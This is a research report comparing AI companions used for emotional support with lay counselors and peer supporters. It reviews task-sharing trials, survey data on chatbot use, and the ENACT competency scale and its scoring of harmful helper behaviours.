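# What AI companions can learn from the training of lay counselors and peer supporters

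## Who are lay counselors and peer supporters, and why compare AI companions with them?

Lay counselors and peer supporters help people through emotional distress without a professional mental health qualification. Health services, charities and humanitarian agencies rely on them, largely because professionals are scarce. Over the years, these organizations have worked out how to select, test and supervise them, and how to take over cases that are too hard for them. AI companions, conversational systems that people now turn to for emotional support, do some of the same work, but they came into wide use before anyone had agreed on comparable rules for them.

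### The shortage behind task-sharing

More than a billion people live with a mental disorder, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025). The global median is 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. Low-income countries have just over one per 100,000 and high-income countries more than 60, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of WHO data, *World mental health today*. At one per 100,000, a country of 20 million people has about 200 mental health workers. The effect on care is clearest for psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. Fewer than one in ten people with psychosis in low-income countries receive care, compared with more than half in richer countries, though only 22 countries gave WHO enough data to judge.

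This treatment gap is smaller in wealthy countries, but it still exists. Four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year report receiving no mental health services, as McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. The shortage of professionals is only one cause. WHO also blames cost, poor access and stigma, which keeps people from seeking help even where a service exists (*Psychological interventions implementation manual*, 2024).

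Training a psychiatrist takes ten years or more, so hiring more specialists is a slow remedy at best. A quicker one is task-sharing, in which trained nonspecialists do work that specialists normally do. Many writers call it task-shifting. *Building capacity in mental health interventions in low resource countries* (Murray, Dorsey and colleagues, 2011), which describes the training of more than 100 lay counselors in 12 countries, uses that term. "Sharing" is the better word, because specialists still teach and supervise the nonspecialists and take on the patients whom the nonspecialists cannot help.

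Task-sharing is feasible because lay counselors learn one short treatment rather than psychotherapy in general. A manual sets out what to do in each session, using techniques such as problem solving, stress management or behavioral activation (planning pleasant and necessary activities with someone who has become withdrawn because of depression). WHO now recommends adding such treatments to ordinary health, school and social services because trained and supervised nonspecialists delivered them effectively in trials.

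### A technique or a history

A lay counselor is someone without a professional mental health qualification who has been trained to deliver a defined form of psychological help. In a well-known example from rural Pakistan, community health workers learned to treat depression in new and expectant mothers with a form of cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on the links between a person's thoughts, mood and actions. The training prepared them to deliver this one treatment to these women, but it did not make them therapists. Murray and colleagues report that supervision was the most valuable part of the training.

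Peer supporters use their own experience of mental illness, addiction or recovery to support others, and they often hold a certificate. In the US state of Georgia, people in recovery can train as certified peer specialists and work for pay in mental health services. A peer specialist might tell a man just out of a psychiatric ward how she got through her own first weeks at home, and go with him to his next appointment.

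Lay counselors are meant to help by applying a technique, and a supervisor can check against a manual whether they are following it. Peer supporters draw on their own experience of similar problems, which no manual can supply and no checklist can fully capture. In practice the roles overlap, and the same person can fill both. WHO includes people with lived experience of mental health conditions among those whom programs can train to deliver psychological treatment, and considers that experience a possible asset if the candidate is currently emotionally stable.

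### What stands in for a license

A program that sends nonprofessionals to people in distress can't rely on professional credentials to ensure that they will do more good than harm. It usually relies on selection, competency, supervision and escalation instead.

Selection matters because some attitudes are hard to change through training. WHO advises programs to look for compassion, reliability and a nonjudgmental manner, to exclude anyone with a history of violence, exploitation or abuse, and to use role plays and case studies in interviews to see how candidates react. Some trainers in Murray and colleagues' group score the interview role play against preset criteria, including how well the candidate takes coaching. This is sensible to test because a supervisor will be correcting the counselor's work for months.

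A competency is an ability that an assessor can observe and score in what a helper says and does, as distinct from what the helper knows. Lay counselors need foundational helping skills, such as building rapport and protecting confidentiality, which apply to every treatment, and technique-specific skills, which apply to a particular one. Programs test both by watching the helper, usually in a role play and ideally before, during and after the course. The distinction between knowing and doing matters because short one-off courses, which Murray and colleagues call the "train and hope" approach, may add to what people know, but they leave practice unchanged, even among specialists. In most of Murray and colleagues' own courses, about an hour of coached role play follows every half hour of lecture.

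For a long time, each program judged competency in its own way. *Competency-based training and supervision* (Kohrt, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) describes growing numbers of unlicensed helpers and no standard way to ensure that they could work safely. WHO and UNICEF responded with EQUIP, a free set of tools for assessing, training and supervising helpers, including ENACT, a scale for basic helping skills. In the two years after EQUIP's public launch in March 2022, 794 training programs in 36 countries used the platform, and assessors recorded 10,001 competency assessments of 3,760 trainees. That is fewer than three assessments per trainee, roughly what testing before and after a course would produce.

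In supervision, someone with more training or experience regularly reviews a helper's real cases and can correct the helper. WHO treats it as compulsory and suggests a session every week or two. The supervisor talks through cases, coaches weak skills, checks that the helper is delivering the treatment as written and watches for strain from the work. Some supervisors also sit in on sessions, if the client agrees. The supervisor doesn't have to be a psychologist. Where there are none, an experienced nonspecialist can do the job if someone supervises them too.

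Escalation means bringing in a person or service with more training or authority when a case exceeds the helper's role. The program has to know in advance which local services will take a referral, and the helper has to know whom to call when a client seems in imminent danger. WHO supplies a suicide risk form for nonspecialists. WHO lets programs adapt a great deal to local custom, including the clothes in the illustrations, but it lists dropping the suicide risk assessment as incorrect, even if people find the assessment culturally insensitive. The correct adaptation is to add the names of local services that can take the person.

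Each of the four parts has little effect without the others. A counselor who passed every role play may develop bad habits with real clients, and only supervision will reveal them. An instruction to refer clients is of little use in a district with nowhere to send them.

### What an AI companion is

In this report, an AI companion is any conversational AI system that people use for emotional support, even if it wasn't built for that. Three kinds of product fit this definition. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are designed to answer questions and help with work, but people also confide in them. Relationship apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a character with a name and a personality that users can return to as they would to a friend or partner. Mental health chatbots offer exercises or conversation meant to improve mood. Woebot, which drew on established therapy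 techniques, was the best known of these until its maker closed the app in 2025.

The boundaries between AI companions and other chatbots are not firm. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) groups Character.AI with ChatGPT, as products that make no claim to address mental health. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* groups Replika with Woebot, as products marketed for mental health support. People often use these products for purposes other than those they are sold for, so it is more practical to define AI companions by use. That definition also covers the largest products. Among Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI, according to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Those percentages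 cover every use of each product, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the confiding happens on ChatGPT.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives the best figures for American adults. In February 2026, 10% of them, or more than 25 million people, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The survey covered 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half of them never use a chatbot, so roughly one chatbot user in five uses one for emotional support or advice. This use is reported by 20% of adults under 30 and 2% of those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

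Other surveys give higher numbers, mostly because they count something else. In May 2026, Elon University put the share of "AI companion users" at 27% of adult internet users, but this included people who use a chatbot only for amusement. Half of the group agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, which is 13 or 14% of adult internet users and close to Pew's result. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study limited to adults who already use generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. Nearly a third of them had used it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. The second figure matters more for safety because people in severe distress appear to be overrepresented among those who use AI this way.

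Young people are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which corresponds to about eight million people. The share was 13.1% in the team's previous survey, which used slightly different wording. The newer paper dates that survey to 2024, but the original report, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, dates it to February and March 2025, which would make the rise much faster. Most of those who had asked for advice found it at least somewhat helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody about it. In France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 have discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional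 support, survey shows*. Such conversations were easy with a chatbot for 51% of them and with a psychologist for 37%, but more found them easy with friends and parents.

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates range from 3% to 70% of AI users. A range that wide mostly reflects differences in sampling and wording. For the general population, Pew's 10% is a safer estimate, with about twice that for young people.

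### The case for comparing them

The American Psychological Association reminds people who use chatbots that licensed therapists in the United States answer to a code of ethics and a state board, complete specialized clinical training and must report potential harm to the client or others. The health worker in Pakistan and ChatGPT both talk with people in distress without such a license. They also meet much the same need. The association attributes the appeal of chatbots to too few providers, high cost, shame and mistrust of health systems, which are largely the reasons WHO gives for the treatment gap. A policy brief describes AI's role in its title, *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*.

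The rules for lay helpers offer a standard for AI companions that lies between two others. Most of the world's trained helpers would also fail the standard set for a clinical psychologist, and the standard for a search engine or a diary is hardly a standard at all. Lay helpers' rules are meant for people who can do real good within certain limits but cause real damage if they exceed them. However, those people see only a few clients at a time and can call a supervisor, so we can't assume that all the rules will suit AI companions.

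One person in the Elon survey described AI as a place to "vent my suicidal feelings without fear of judgment or action." A lay counselor who heard about such feelings would have to assess the risk and, if the danger seemed imminent, contact a supervisor. The respondent valued the chatbot because it would do neither, and might not have told a counselor about these feelings. Should an AI companion follow the counselor's rule, and if so, whom should it contact? Standards for selection, competency and supervision raise similar questions about which could apply to software, what form they would take, and what evidence would show that they make users safer.

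## Does help from trained nonprofessionals work?

Help from trained nonprofessionals usually works for depression and anxiety. People who see a trained lay counselor tend to improve more than people who get the care available locally, and in a large North American trial they did about as well as people who saw specialists. The evidence comes from programs that chose their helpers carefully and kept supervising them, and the trials excluded many people at the greatest risk.

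### Lay counselors compared with ordinary care

The Friendship Bench, which began in Zimbabwe in 2006, is one of the best-known programs. A patient sits on a bench in a quiet spot outside a clinic with a lay health worker, often an older woman whom people call "grandmother". Over six sessions they work through problem-solving therapy, in which the patient names her problems, chooses one and plans what to do about it. The health worker follows a script and is supervised by a mental health professional. She talks about *kufungisisa*, Shona for "thinking too much", and avoids the word "depression", which many patients find stigmatizing.

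Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016) tested the Friendship Bench in *Effect of a Primary Care–Based Psychological Intervention*. They randomized 24 clinics in Harare, with 573 patients in total, so that everyone at a clinic received the same care. Half the clinics offered the program, and the rest gave their usual care plus information and support about common mental disorders. After six months, 13.7% of the Friendship Bench patients had symptoms of depression, compared with 49.9% of the others. On those figures, roughly one fewer person had symptoms of depression for every three the program treated.

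That is an unusually large effect, and it may not hold up in everyday use. *Evaluating implementation research outcomes for a task-sharing mental health intervention* (Patena, Adenikinju and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven studies of how the Friendship Bench works in practice, all from Zimbabwe. Only the Harare trial was randomized. Another study followed a routine service from 2010 to 2014. Fourteen of its 15 health workers stayed for the whole period, but only 5.7% of patients had four or more sessions. The trial offered the full course, so a service where so few patients come close to finishing it may not get the same results.

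*Effectiveness of non-medical health worker-led counselling on psychological distress* (Markkula, Lehti and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar gap in rural Nepal. The researchers randomized 287 people who had come to a health post and scored high on a distress questionnaire. Lay counselors with six months of training gave half of them five sessions of about 45 minutes, covering problem solving, emotional support and coping. Six months later, depression scores had fallen by at least half for about 81% of the counseled group, against about 42% of the comparison group.

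The comparison group received "enhanced usual care." In Nepal this meant seeing a health worker who had taken a five-day course on mental disorders and a three-day refresher, at a health post with an unreliable supply of psychiatric drugs. The counselors' clients got several hours of individual attention that the other patients did not, and some of the benefit may have come from the attention alone. Clients also knew they were getting counseling, which may have affected how they answered the questionnaires.

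Averages across many trials are more modest. Karyotaki and colleagues (2022), in *Association of task-shared psychological interventions with depression outcomes*, pooled the individual records of 4,145 people from 11 trials in low- and middle-income countries. Task-shared treatment reduced depression by 0.32 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions did, and it raised the odds of remission by a factor of 1.87. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. The equivalent figure for the Nepal trial was 0.72.)

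A newer and narrower review, *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* (Othman, Blekkenhorst and colleagues, 2026), found a slightly smaller effect. It included only trials of behavioral activation in which the helpers had no clinical background. The average effect across the six trials was 0.28 standard deviations, but the results varied widely, and the reviewers rated all six at high risk of bias. Someone planning a new program should probably expect an effect of about this size and treat the Harare result as a best case.

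Some programs show no benefit over the care they are compared with. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for reducing depressive symptoms among women* reports that a South African trial of task-sharing for depression around childbirth found no significant advantage over enhanced usual care. The review suggests several possible reasons, including weaker supervision, more vulnerable participants and better ordinary care, which leaves a lay counselor less to add.

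Most of these trials studied adults, but the heaviest users of chatbots for emotional support are young. *Mental health interventions for adolescents with depression and anxiety* (Yin, Tian and Auslander, 2026) reviewed 22 trials with 2,336 participants aged 10 to 19, all with symptoms too mild for a diagnosis. Programs led by nonspecialists looked promising for depression, but it was unclear whether they work as well for anxiety. The review compared specialist-led programs in some trials with nonspecialist-led programs in others, so differences in the treatment or setting could explain part of the findings.

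Task-sharing can also help prevent mental disorders. *Comparative efficacy of task-sharing psychosocial interventions for preventing common mental disorders* (Purgato, Prina and colleagues, 2026) covered 10,747 participants in low- and middle-income countries. The evidence was stronger for programs aimed at people with early symptoms or a raised risk than for programs offered to everyone.

### Lay counselors compared with specialists

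Ordinary care in many of these places is minimal, so comparing lay counselors with specialists is a harder test than comparing them with ordinary care. Singla, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression*, knew of no earlier trial in which different kinds of provider gave the same treatment for depression around childbirth. Their own trial, SUMMIT, took place in the United States and Canada.

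SUMMIT enrolled 1,230 people who were pregnant or had recently given birth and had symptoms of depression. All of them were to have six to eight weekly sessions of behavioral activation from the same manual. The researchers randomly assigned them to four arms:

- a nonspecialist by video (472 people)
- a nonspecialist in person (145)
- a specialist by video (469)
- a specialist in person (144)

The in-person arms were smaller because the pandemic interrupted them. The nonspecialists were nurses, midwives and doulas (who support women through pregnancy and birth), and none had mental health training. The specialists were psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers with at least five years' experience giving psychotherapy.

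The main outcome was the score on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which runs from 0 to 30, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. Participants started at an average of 15.8. Three months after randomization, those assigned a nonspecialist averaged 9.27 and those assigned a specialist averaged 8.91.

An ordinary trial can't easily show whether those two results are equally good. If it finds no significant difference between two treatments, they may be equally effective, or the trial may have been too small to reveal the difference. SUMMIT was a noninferiority trial, which tests only whether the new treatment is unacceptably worse than the other. Before looking at the results, the researchers set a margin, which is how much worse the new treatment could be and still be acceptable. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences that would fit the data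 reasonably well. If even the worst end of that range is inside the margin, they conclude that the new treatment is noninferior.

Singla and colleagues set the noninferiority margin at 10%, or 0.89 points. The nonspecialists' patients scored 0.36 points worse on average, with an upper confidence limit of 0.86 points for the difference. Because that limit was below the margin, the nonspecialists met the criterion for noninferiority.

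The nonspecialists narrowly passed the noninferiority test. SUMMIT used a one-sided 95% limit, whereas many noninferiority trials use a stricter 97.5% limit. On the published figures, the stricter limit would be about 0.96, just outside the margin, although the nonspecialists would still pass in the analysis that adjusts for differences between patients. This makes little practical difference. Earlier research puts the smallest clinically important change on the scale at about four points, with 1.4 at the low end of the estimate, so even a true difference of 0.96 would be hard for a patient to notice.

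The trial also found no evidence that patients with severe symptoms did worse with a nonspecialist, and treatment by video was noninferior to treatment in person. At the start, 61% of participants wanted a specialist and fewer than 2% wanted a nonspecialist, but by the end satisfaction was almost the same with either kind of provider (3.40 and 3.44 out of 4).

SUMMIT had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the treatment and how much would have happened anyway. The few participants who attended no sessions ended with an average score of 11.03, compared with 8.98 for those who attended at least one, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Singla and colleagues rely on earlier trials in which behavioral activation did better than no treatment, and they argue that withholding it would have been unethical. Seventy percent of the participants had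 a university degree, and the nonspecialists already worked in health care. Volunteers without health care experience might not do as well.

### An app for the technique and a peer for the empathy

Community health workers in rural Pakistan learned to treat depressed mothers using the Thinking Healthy Programme. In the original trial, 77% of treated women recovered, against 47% in the comparison group. The programme was then hard to expand, because the health workers had many other duties and the quality of training and supervision slipped.

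Rahman, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers*, tried dividing the work between a helper and a tablet app. The app delivered most of the cognitive behavioral therapy through stories in which animated characters, including a therapist and several depressed mothers, dealt with problems common in the area. The helper visited a woman at home, chose stories that matched her situation, and paused them to talk with her, and sometimes her family, about her own life. Using the app gave the helper more time to listen and encourage her.

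The helpers were 50 local women with no health care experience. The researchers call them peers because they had been through the difficulties of motherhood. They had not necessarily had depression, so they were peer supporters only in a loose sense. An experienced peer trained them for 18 hours, and a specialist supervised the trainers remotely.

The trial randomized 70 village clusters and enrolled 980 women with a major depressive episode. Women in half the clusters received the app and a peer, while the rest received the original program from community health workers, who had taken a five-day course in it and had monthly supervision from specialists. Three months after giving birth, 92.3% of the women in the app-and-peer group no longer had a depressive episode, compared with 83.5% in the other group.

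A higher remission rate is better, so the margin works in the opposite direction from SUMMIT's. The researchers had decided to accept a rate up to 10 percentage points lower than the health workers'. The original program had beaten its comparison group by 30 points, so this margin would have preserved about two-thirds of the benefit. The app-and-peer group's rate was 8.9 points higher than the health workers', with a lower confidence limit of 4.25 points. By six months the gap had shrunk to about three points and was no longer statistically significant. The new version seems to have helped women recover sooner, which matters when they are caring for a newborn.

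This trial compared peers with other nonspecialists, not with specialists. Both the helper and the method of delivery differed, so we can't tell whether the app or the peer was responsible for the results. The app was also very different from an AI companion, because its stories had been written in advance with local women and it didn't have to respond to anything a depressed woman said.

### Who was left out, and how researchers recorded harm

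SUMMIT excluded people with active suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or substance misuse, as well as anyone who was already in psychotherapy or had suffered a stillbirth or the death of a baby. The Nepal trial excluded people with psychotic symptoms or signs of suicidality and arranged other treatment for them. It turned away seven people for psychosis and none for suicidality. The researchers in Pakistan excluded women who needed hospital care for a physical or psychiatric illness.

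The remission figures also omit many of the women who had most reason to be depressed. Of the 134 women in Pakistan whom the researchers could not assess at three months, 78 had lost their babies. Rahman and colleagues got almost the same result when they estimated the missing outcomes statistically, but such estimates are based on the women who stayed in the trial, most of whom were not grieving.

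These exclusions were reasonable, since the excluded people needed more than a short course of counseling. But the safety record therefore covers only people who had passed a screening, whereas anyone can start a conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, including the people these trials excluded.

To check for harm during treatment, the SUMMIT staff recorded deaths, life-threatening events, hospital stays and other serious medical events, as well as new suicidal intent, psychosis or mania. They found 18 serious adverse events, six of which were fetal or infant deaths, and two less serious events. An independent safety board reviewed every case and attributed none to the trial. The rates were similar for patients treated by specialists and nonspecialists.

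This is only partly reassuring. About 550 people had at least one session with a nonspecialist in SUMMIT. Even if the treatment seriously harmed none of them, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 200. Most smaller harms would have gone unrecorded. If a counselor gave bad advice, broke confidentiality or left a client feeling judged, the client would appear in the safety data only if an event on the list followed.

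The Pakistan trial used a broader list of adverse events, which included domestic violence, neglect of the baby and a worsening of the woman's condition. Two women deteriorated because of domestic violence, one in each group, and the team referred both for further care. The researchers linked no adverse events to the treatment. Assessors looked for harm at three and six months, but in between the researchers relied on the helpers to report it, and helpers might not notice harm they were causing.

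### Why the parts are hard to separate

Before treating anyone in the main part of SUMMIT, nurses and midwives had to complete the training, pass role-play assessments, treat up to two patients under supervision and prove competent. Clinical leaders then continued to supervise them and rate recordings of their sessions. The specialists took the same course and had to meet the same standard, but their later supervision was looser. The trial therefore compared closely supervised nonspecialists with loosely supervised specialists. A hospital can expect similar results if it copies the whole arrangement, but not if it gives nurses the manual without supervision, because everyone in SUMMIT was supervised.

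The same is true of the other trials. The Friendship Bench patients got a trusted local woman, a script and a supervised program all at once. In Nepal, the counselors also had at least three years of counseling experience before the trial and could phone for advice on difficult cases. Any of these might account for much of the benefit or very little of it.

Papola and Patel (2025), in *Towards person-centered care in global mental health*, make a similar complaint about the treatments themselves. Most treatments combine several techniques with elements common to all counseling, such as the counselor's attitude. Nearly all the trials compare the whole combination with an inactive condition, and few test the components separately.

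Statistical analysis can partly show which parts of a program help. Purgato, Sijbrandij and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimising and personalising task-shared psychosocial interventions for common mental disorders* that the elements that make task-shared treatment effective "remain largely unknown". They analyzed individual data from 34 trials with 10,612 participants. The trials had tested different combinations of techniques, so the team could estimate how much each technique added. The best results came from behavioral activation, problem management and strengthening social support. These are all things a counselor does with a client. The method is less suited to studying how helpers are selected or supervised, because it compares programs that have a component with programs that don't, and most programs select and supervise their helpers in some way.

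A direct test of supervision or competency assessment would randomly assign some helpers to work without it. An ethics committee might well refuse, particularly if the trial also removed the procedure for suicidal clients. The trial would also have to be very large, because serious harm is rare. Researchers would need more than 20,000 clients to show that supervision cut a harm from four clients in 1,000 to two. In SUMMIT, helpers' fidelity to the manual was not correlated with symptoms, so the study did not support the intuitive idea that following the manual more closely leads to better results.

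Programs have good practical reasons for keeping every part, but the trials support the parts only in combination. A company that only put its AI companion through a competency assessment could not cite SUMMIT or the Friendship Bench as evidence that the product was safe.

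## Which skills must a lay counselor show?

A lay counselor must show basic helping skills, from listening well to asking about suicide, and must do nothing that could harm the client. The nurses and midwives in SUMMIT had to pass role plays before they treated patients. Many programs now run similar tests with EQUIP, a free set of tools from WHO and UNICEF. EQUIP's main test of basic skills is ENACT, a scale on which one harmful behavior cancels anything the helper did well on the same item. ENACT scores suggest that a few days of training can stop much of this harmful behavior, but that most people still aren't competent afterward.

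### What EQUIP provides

A rater using EQUIP can watch a role play or a session with a real client, live or recorded, and helpers can also rate themselves or each other, according to *Perspectives on competency-based feedback for training non-specialists to deliver psychological interventions*.

In a role play, every helper meets the same client, played by an actor who can bring up suicide on cue without putting anyone in danger. *Piloting competency assessments for an evidence-based brief psychological intervention* (Hemmo, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test at a hospital in Zurich. Each helper had 15 minutes to learn about the distress of someone they were meeting for the first time. The actor had five topics to raise, including confidentiality, family and suicidal thoughts, and could prompt the helper up to three times on each.

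WHO and UNICEF developed EQUIP between 2018 and 2023. Kohrt and colleagues describe how the developers sought agreement on which competencies mattered, tried out the role plays and software, and then piloted the tools in courses for nonspecialists. ENACT is for work with adults and now exists in 14 languages. A related scale, WeACT, is for work with children and adolescents, and other tools cover particular treatments. WHO and UNICEF's compendium, *Ensuring Quality in Psychosocial and Mental Health Care (EQUIP)*, contains the foundational tools and guidance on using them in training and supervision.

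WHO and UNICEF's separate *Foundational helping skills training manual* is for people who teach the skills. It came out in July 2025, according to Partners In Health (2026), a health charity whose Peruvian branch helped test the course. Trainers can choose just the modules their helpers need.

### The 15 items

ENACT covers the foundational helping skills, which researchers also call common factors. Each of its 15 items is one competency.

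Two of the items are nonverbal communication, which includes active listening, and verbal communication. Trainers in Nepal and Uganda set aside extra time in their verbal communication teaching for turning closed questions, which invite a yes or no, into open ones. Interrupting the client is a harmful behavior on the verbal communication item.

Four items are about trust. The helper has to explain confidentiality, build rapport without saying too much about herself, explore the client's feelings, and show empathy and warmth. Exploring feelings includes normalizing them, or helping the client see them as an understandable reaction. Encouraging a client to share feelings is a basic skill, but forcing a client to describe them is harmful.

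Three items concern the client's problem. The helper finds out how it affects the client's daily life, asks what the client thinks is causing it, and assesses the risk of harm, including suicide.

The other six cover what the helper and client do about the problem:

- involving family members or other people close to the client
- setting goals together
- promoting realistic hope
- building on ways of coping that the client has already tried
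- psychoeducation, or explaining the problem and the help available in terms the client uses
- asking the client for feedback

The Friendship Bench, for example, puts things in the client's terms by using *kufungisisa* instead of "depression." "Realistic" matters because a kind person can easily give false hope. *Integrating competency-based assessment into training with peer counsellors providing support at scale* (Wogrin, Bernays and colleagues, 2025) describes young peer supporters in Zimbabwe doing role plays about living with HIV. One "client" was afraid of dying from HIV as her mother had. The peer supporter tried to comfort her by saying "you won't die from HIV," which left her no room to talk about the fear.

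### How one harmful behavior decides a score

The first version of ENACT, from Nepal, had 18 items and three levels. Early raters had only labels such as "minimal use" and "effective use" to go by and couldn't remember what good performance looked like. In *Development of a scoring system for non-specialist ratings of clinical competence*, Kohrt, Ramaiya and colleagues (2015) therefore replaced the labels with descriptions of what the helper does. On the item about recent life events, a health worker scored 1 for not asking about them, 2 for asking, and 3 for also discussing how they were connected to the client's present state. One health worker scored a 3 in a role play with a client who couldn't sleep and didn't know why. The health worker kept asking until he learned that the client's buffalo, worth about $400, had died some weeks before.

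EQUIP's version keeps the described behaviors but has four levels, the lowest of which is for harm. Each item has a checklist of about 8 to 12 behaviors, some harmful, some basic and some advanced. The rater works through it like this:

1. Tick every behavior on the list that the helper showed.
2. If any harmful behavior has a tick, score the item Level 1 and stop there.
3. If there is no harmful behavior but at least one basic skill is missing, score it Level 2.
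4. If the helper showed every basic skill and no harmful behavior, score it Level 3, which counts as competent.
5. If the helper also showed at least one advanced skill, score it Level 4.

An advanced skill doesn't make up for a missing basic one. Nothing at all makes up for a harmful behavior.

Suppose a helper is warm and attentive throughout a role play. When the actor says he sometimes thinks about killing himself, she stays calm, shows every basic skill on the harm assessment item, and suggests that they write a safety plan together, which is an advanced skill. Her score is now Level 4. Then she tells him that suicide is a sin and that his faith forbids it. The list of harmful behaviors includes lecturing a client with religious or legal reasons against self-harm, so her score on the item drops to Level 1.

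The lecture would barely lower the helper's average score. If she was at Level 3 on the other 14 items, her average across the scale would drop from 3.07 to 2.87 because of the lecture. A colleague who harmed nobody, but missed a basic skill on two items and was at Level 3 on the rest, would also average 2.87. The colleague would need only some more practice, but a supervisor would want to stop the first helper from seeing suicidal clients until she had learned not to lecture them.

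Programs that used the older scale added up the scores, but some also set a minimum for each item. *The effectiveness of Technology-assisted Cascade Training and Supervision of community health workers*, a trial plan from Pakistan, set the satisfactory total at 43 points out of 54 and also required at least 2 out of 3 on every item, so a health worker with a near-perfect total could still fail because of one low score.

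The four-level rule also has drawbacks. Level 1 covers both interrupting a client and lecturing a suicidal one, though the lecture could do much more harm by stopping the client from ever mentioning suicide again. The rule can also hide progress, because a trainee who learns five new skills but keeps one harmful habit stays at the same level. Researchers get around this by counting the ticked behaviors as well as the levels.

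The rule also applies to only one item at a time, so it doesn't determine whether a helper with a single Level 1 may see clients. Hemmo and colleagues think EQUIP assessments could serve as a certification test, but someone would first have to set the pass mark and decide what happens to helpers who fail.

### What 20 hours of training changed

The EQUIP team tested an early version of its course in Nepal, Peru and Uganda in 2020 and 2021. The 160 trainees had no experience of mental health work. Some were students of nursing, public health, social work or psychology, and the others were community health workers, nurses and obstetricians. They trained in groups of about 12 for about 20 hours, usually over four days. Trainers checked the trainees' assessment scores each day to decide what to go over again.

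Each trainee did a ten-minute role play just before the course and another at the end, and raters scored both on ENACT. The analysis covers the 150 people who did both. Before training, 98% of them scored Level 1 on at least one of the 15 items, and the average trainee did so on three.

| Share of the 150 trainees | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (Level 1) on assessing suicide risk and other harm | 94% | 30% |
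| Competent (Level 3 or 4) on assessing suicide risk and other harm | under 1% | 6% |
| Harmful on confidentiality | 61% | 11% |
| Harmful on asking for feedback | 51% | 16% |
| Competent on nonverbal communication | 7% | 18% |

Harmful scores fell sharply, but few trainees became competent. In assessing suicide risk, 64% of trainees finished at Level 2, which is neither harmful nor competent. Trainees in Peru were competent on an average of 0.74 items out of 15 before the course and 0.75 afterward. The average in Uganda rose from 0.59 to 1.00, but this could easily be due to chance. Only Nepal had a clear increase.

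The trainees learned helpful behaviors as well as learning to avoid harmful ones. The number of helpful behaviors they showed rose by 1.32 standard deviations, slightly more than the fall of 1.21 in harmful ones. The levels show less of the gain in helpful behaviors, partly because of the scoring rule. A trainee can leave Level 1 by dropping one harmful behavior, but needs every basic skill on the item to reach Level 3. Someone who learns four of five basic skills is much better at the job but still at Level 2.

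The time limit also counted against them, since ten minutes for 15 items allows only 40 seconds each. The trainers had also treated six items as optional because they seemed too advanced for people new to this work. The researchers expect that a longer course would make more people competent, which seems plausible. Courses that teach a full treatment are much longer. Problem Management Plus (PM+), WHO's five-session program for adults in distress, takes 10 days, or about 80 hours, to teach, according to *PM+ training manual is available*, a notice from IACAPAP, an international child psychiatry association.

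The study had no control group, so trainees may have improved simply because they got used to role plays. The researchers think this is unlikely, because they changed the scenario and gave no feedback on the first test. But the course used items from the same scale, with feedback, so by the end the trainees had a good idea of what a rater would look for. Most of the improvement is still probably due to the course, since few people start asking strangers about suicide within a week without training. The study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts, because the second test took place on the last day of the course or the day after.

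Wogrin and colleagues found a clearer improvement in a smaller group in Zimbabwe. Their 16 peer supporters, aged 19 to 22, already had about a year's experience of helping other young people with HIV, and their supervisors had identified them as needing stronger skills. At the start, 12 of the 16 showed a total of 22 harmful behaviors. At the end of the nine-day course, none did, and 12 showed advanced skills. This study also had no control group. The people who ran the course scored the role plays, and trainees took turns playing the client, which was probably easier than facing an actor with a script. Seven months later, the peer supporters and their supervisors still reported more confidence and better conversations, but this was their own impression rather than the result of another role play.

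### Does saying nothing count as harm?

The meaning of the 94% figure for assessing suicide risk depends on whether a helper who never asks about suicide gets Level 1 or Level 2. The figure does not necessarily mean that nearly every trainee said something damaging to a suicidal person.

The general definition suggests Level 2, which in the three-country study meant "not done or limited demonstration of basic competency." The Swiss results seem consistent with this, since at least six of the 13 helpers didn't ask about risk or protective factors, yet only one scored Level 1 on the item, for giving a religious lecture. However, those helpers failed to follow up after the actor raised suicide himself, which isn't the same as never bringing up the subject.

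There are better reasons to think that never asking did count as harmful in the three-country study. The other items with the most Level 1 scores were confidentiality and asking for feedback, both of which beginners are likely to forget. It seems unlikely that half the trainees did something actively harmful about feedback in ten minutes. The trainees' accounts also fit this reading. An obstetrician in Peru who had already had some teaching on suicide said the idea of raising it directly with a patient had never occurred to them.

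So the 94% were probably mostly people who kept quiet about suicide, and the figure probably fell to 30% mostly because people learned to ask. Keeping quiet is less alarming than saying something cruel, but it can still do harm. After the course, one of the obstetricians began asking about suicide at work. Patients who had said nothing during the appointment sent messages that night asking to talk about "something personal."

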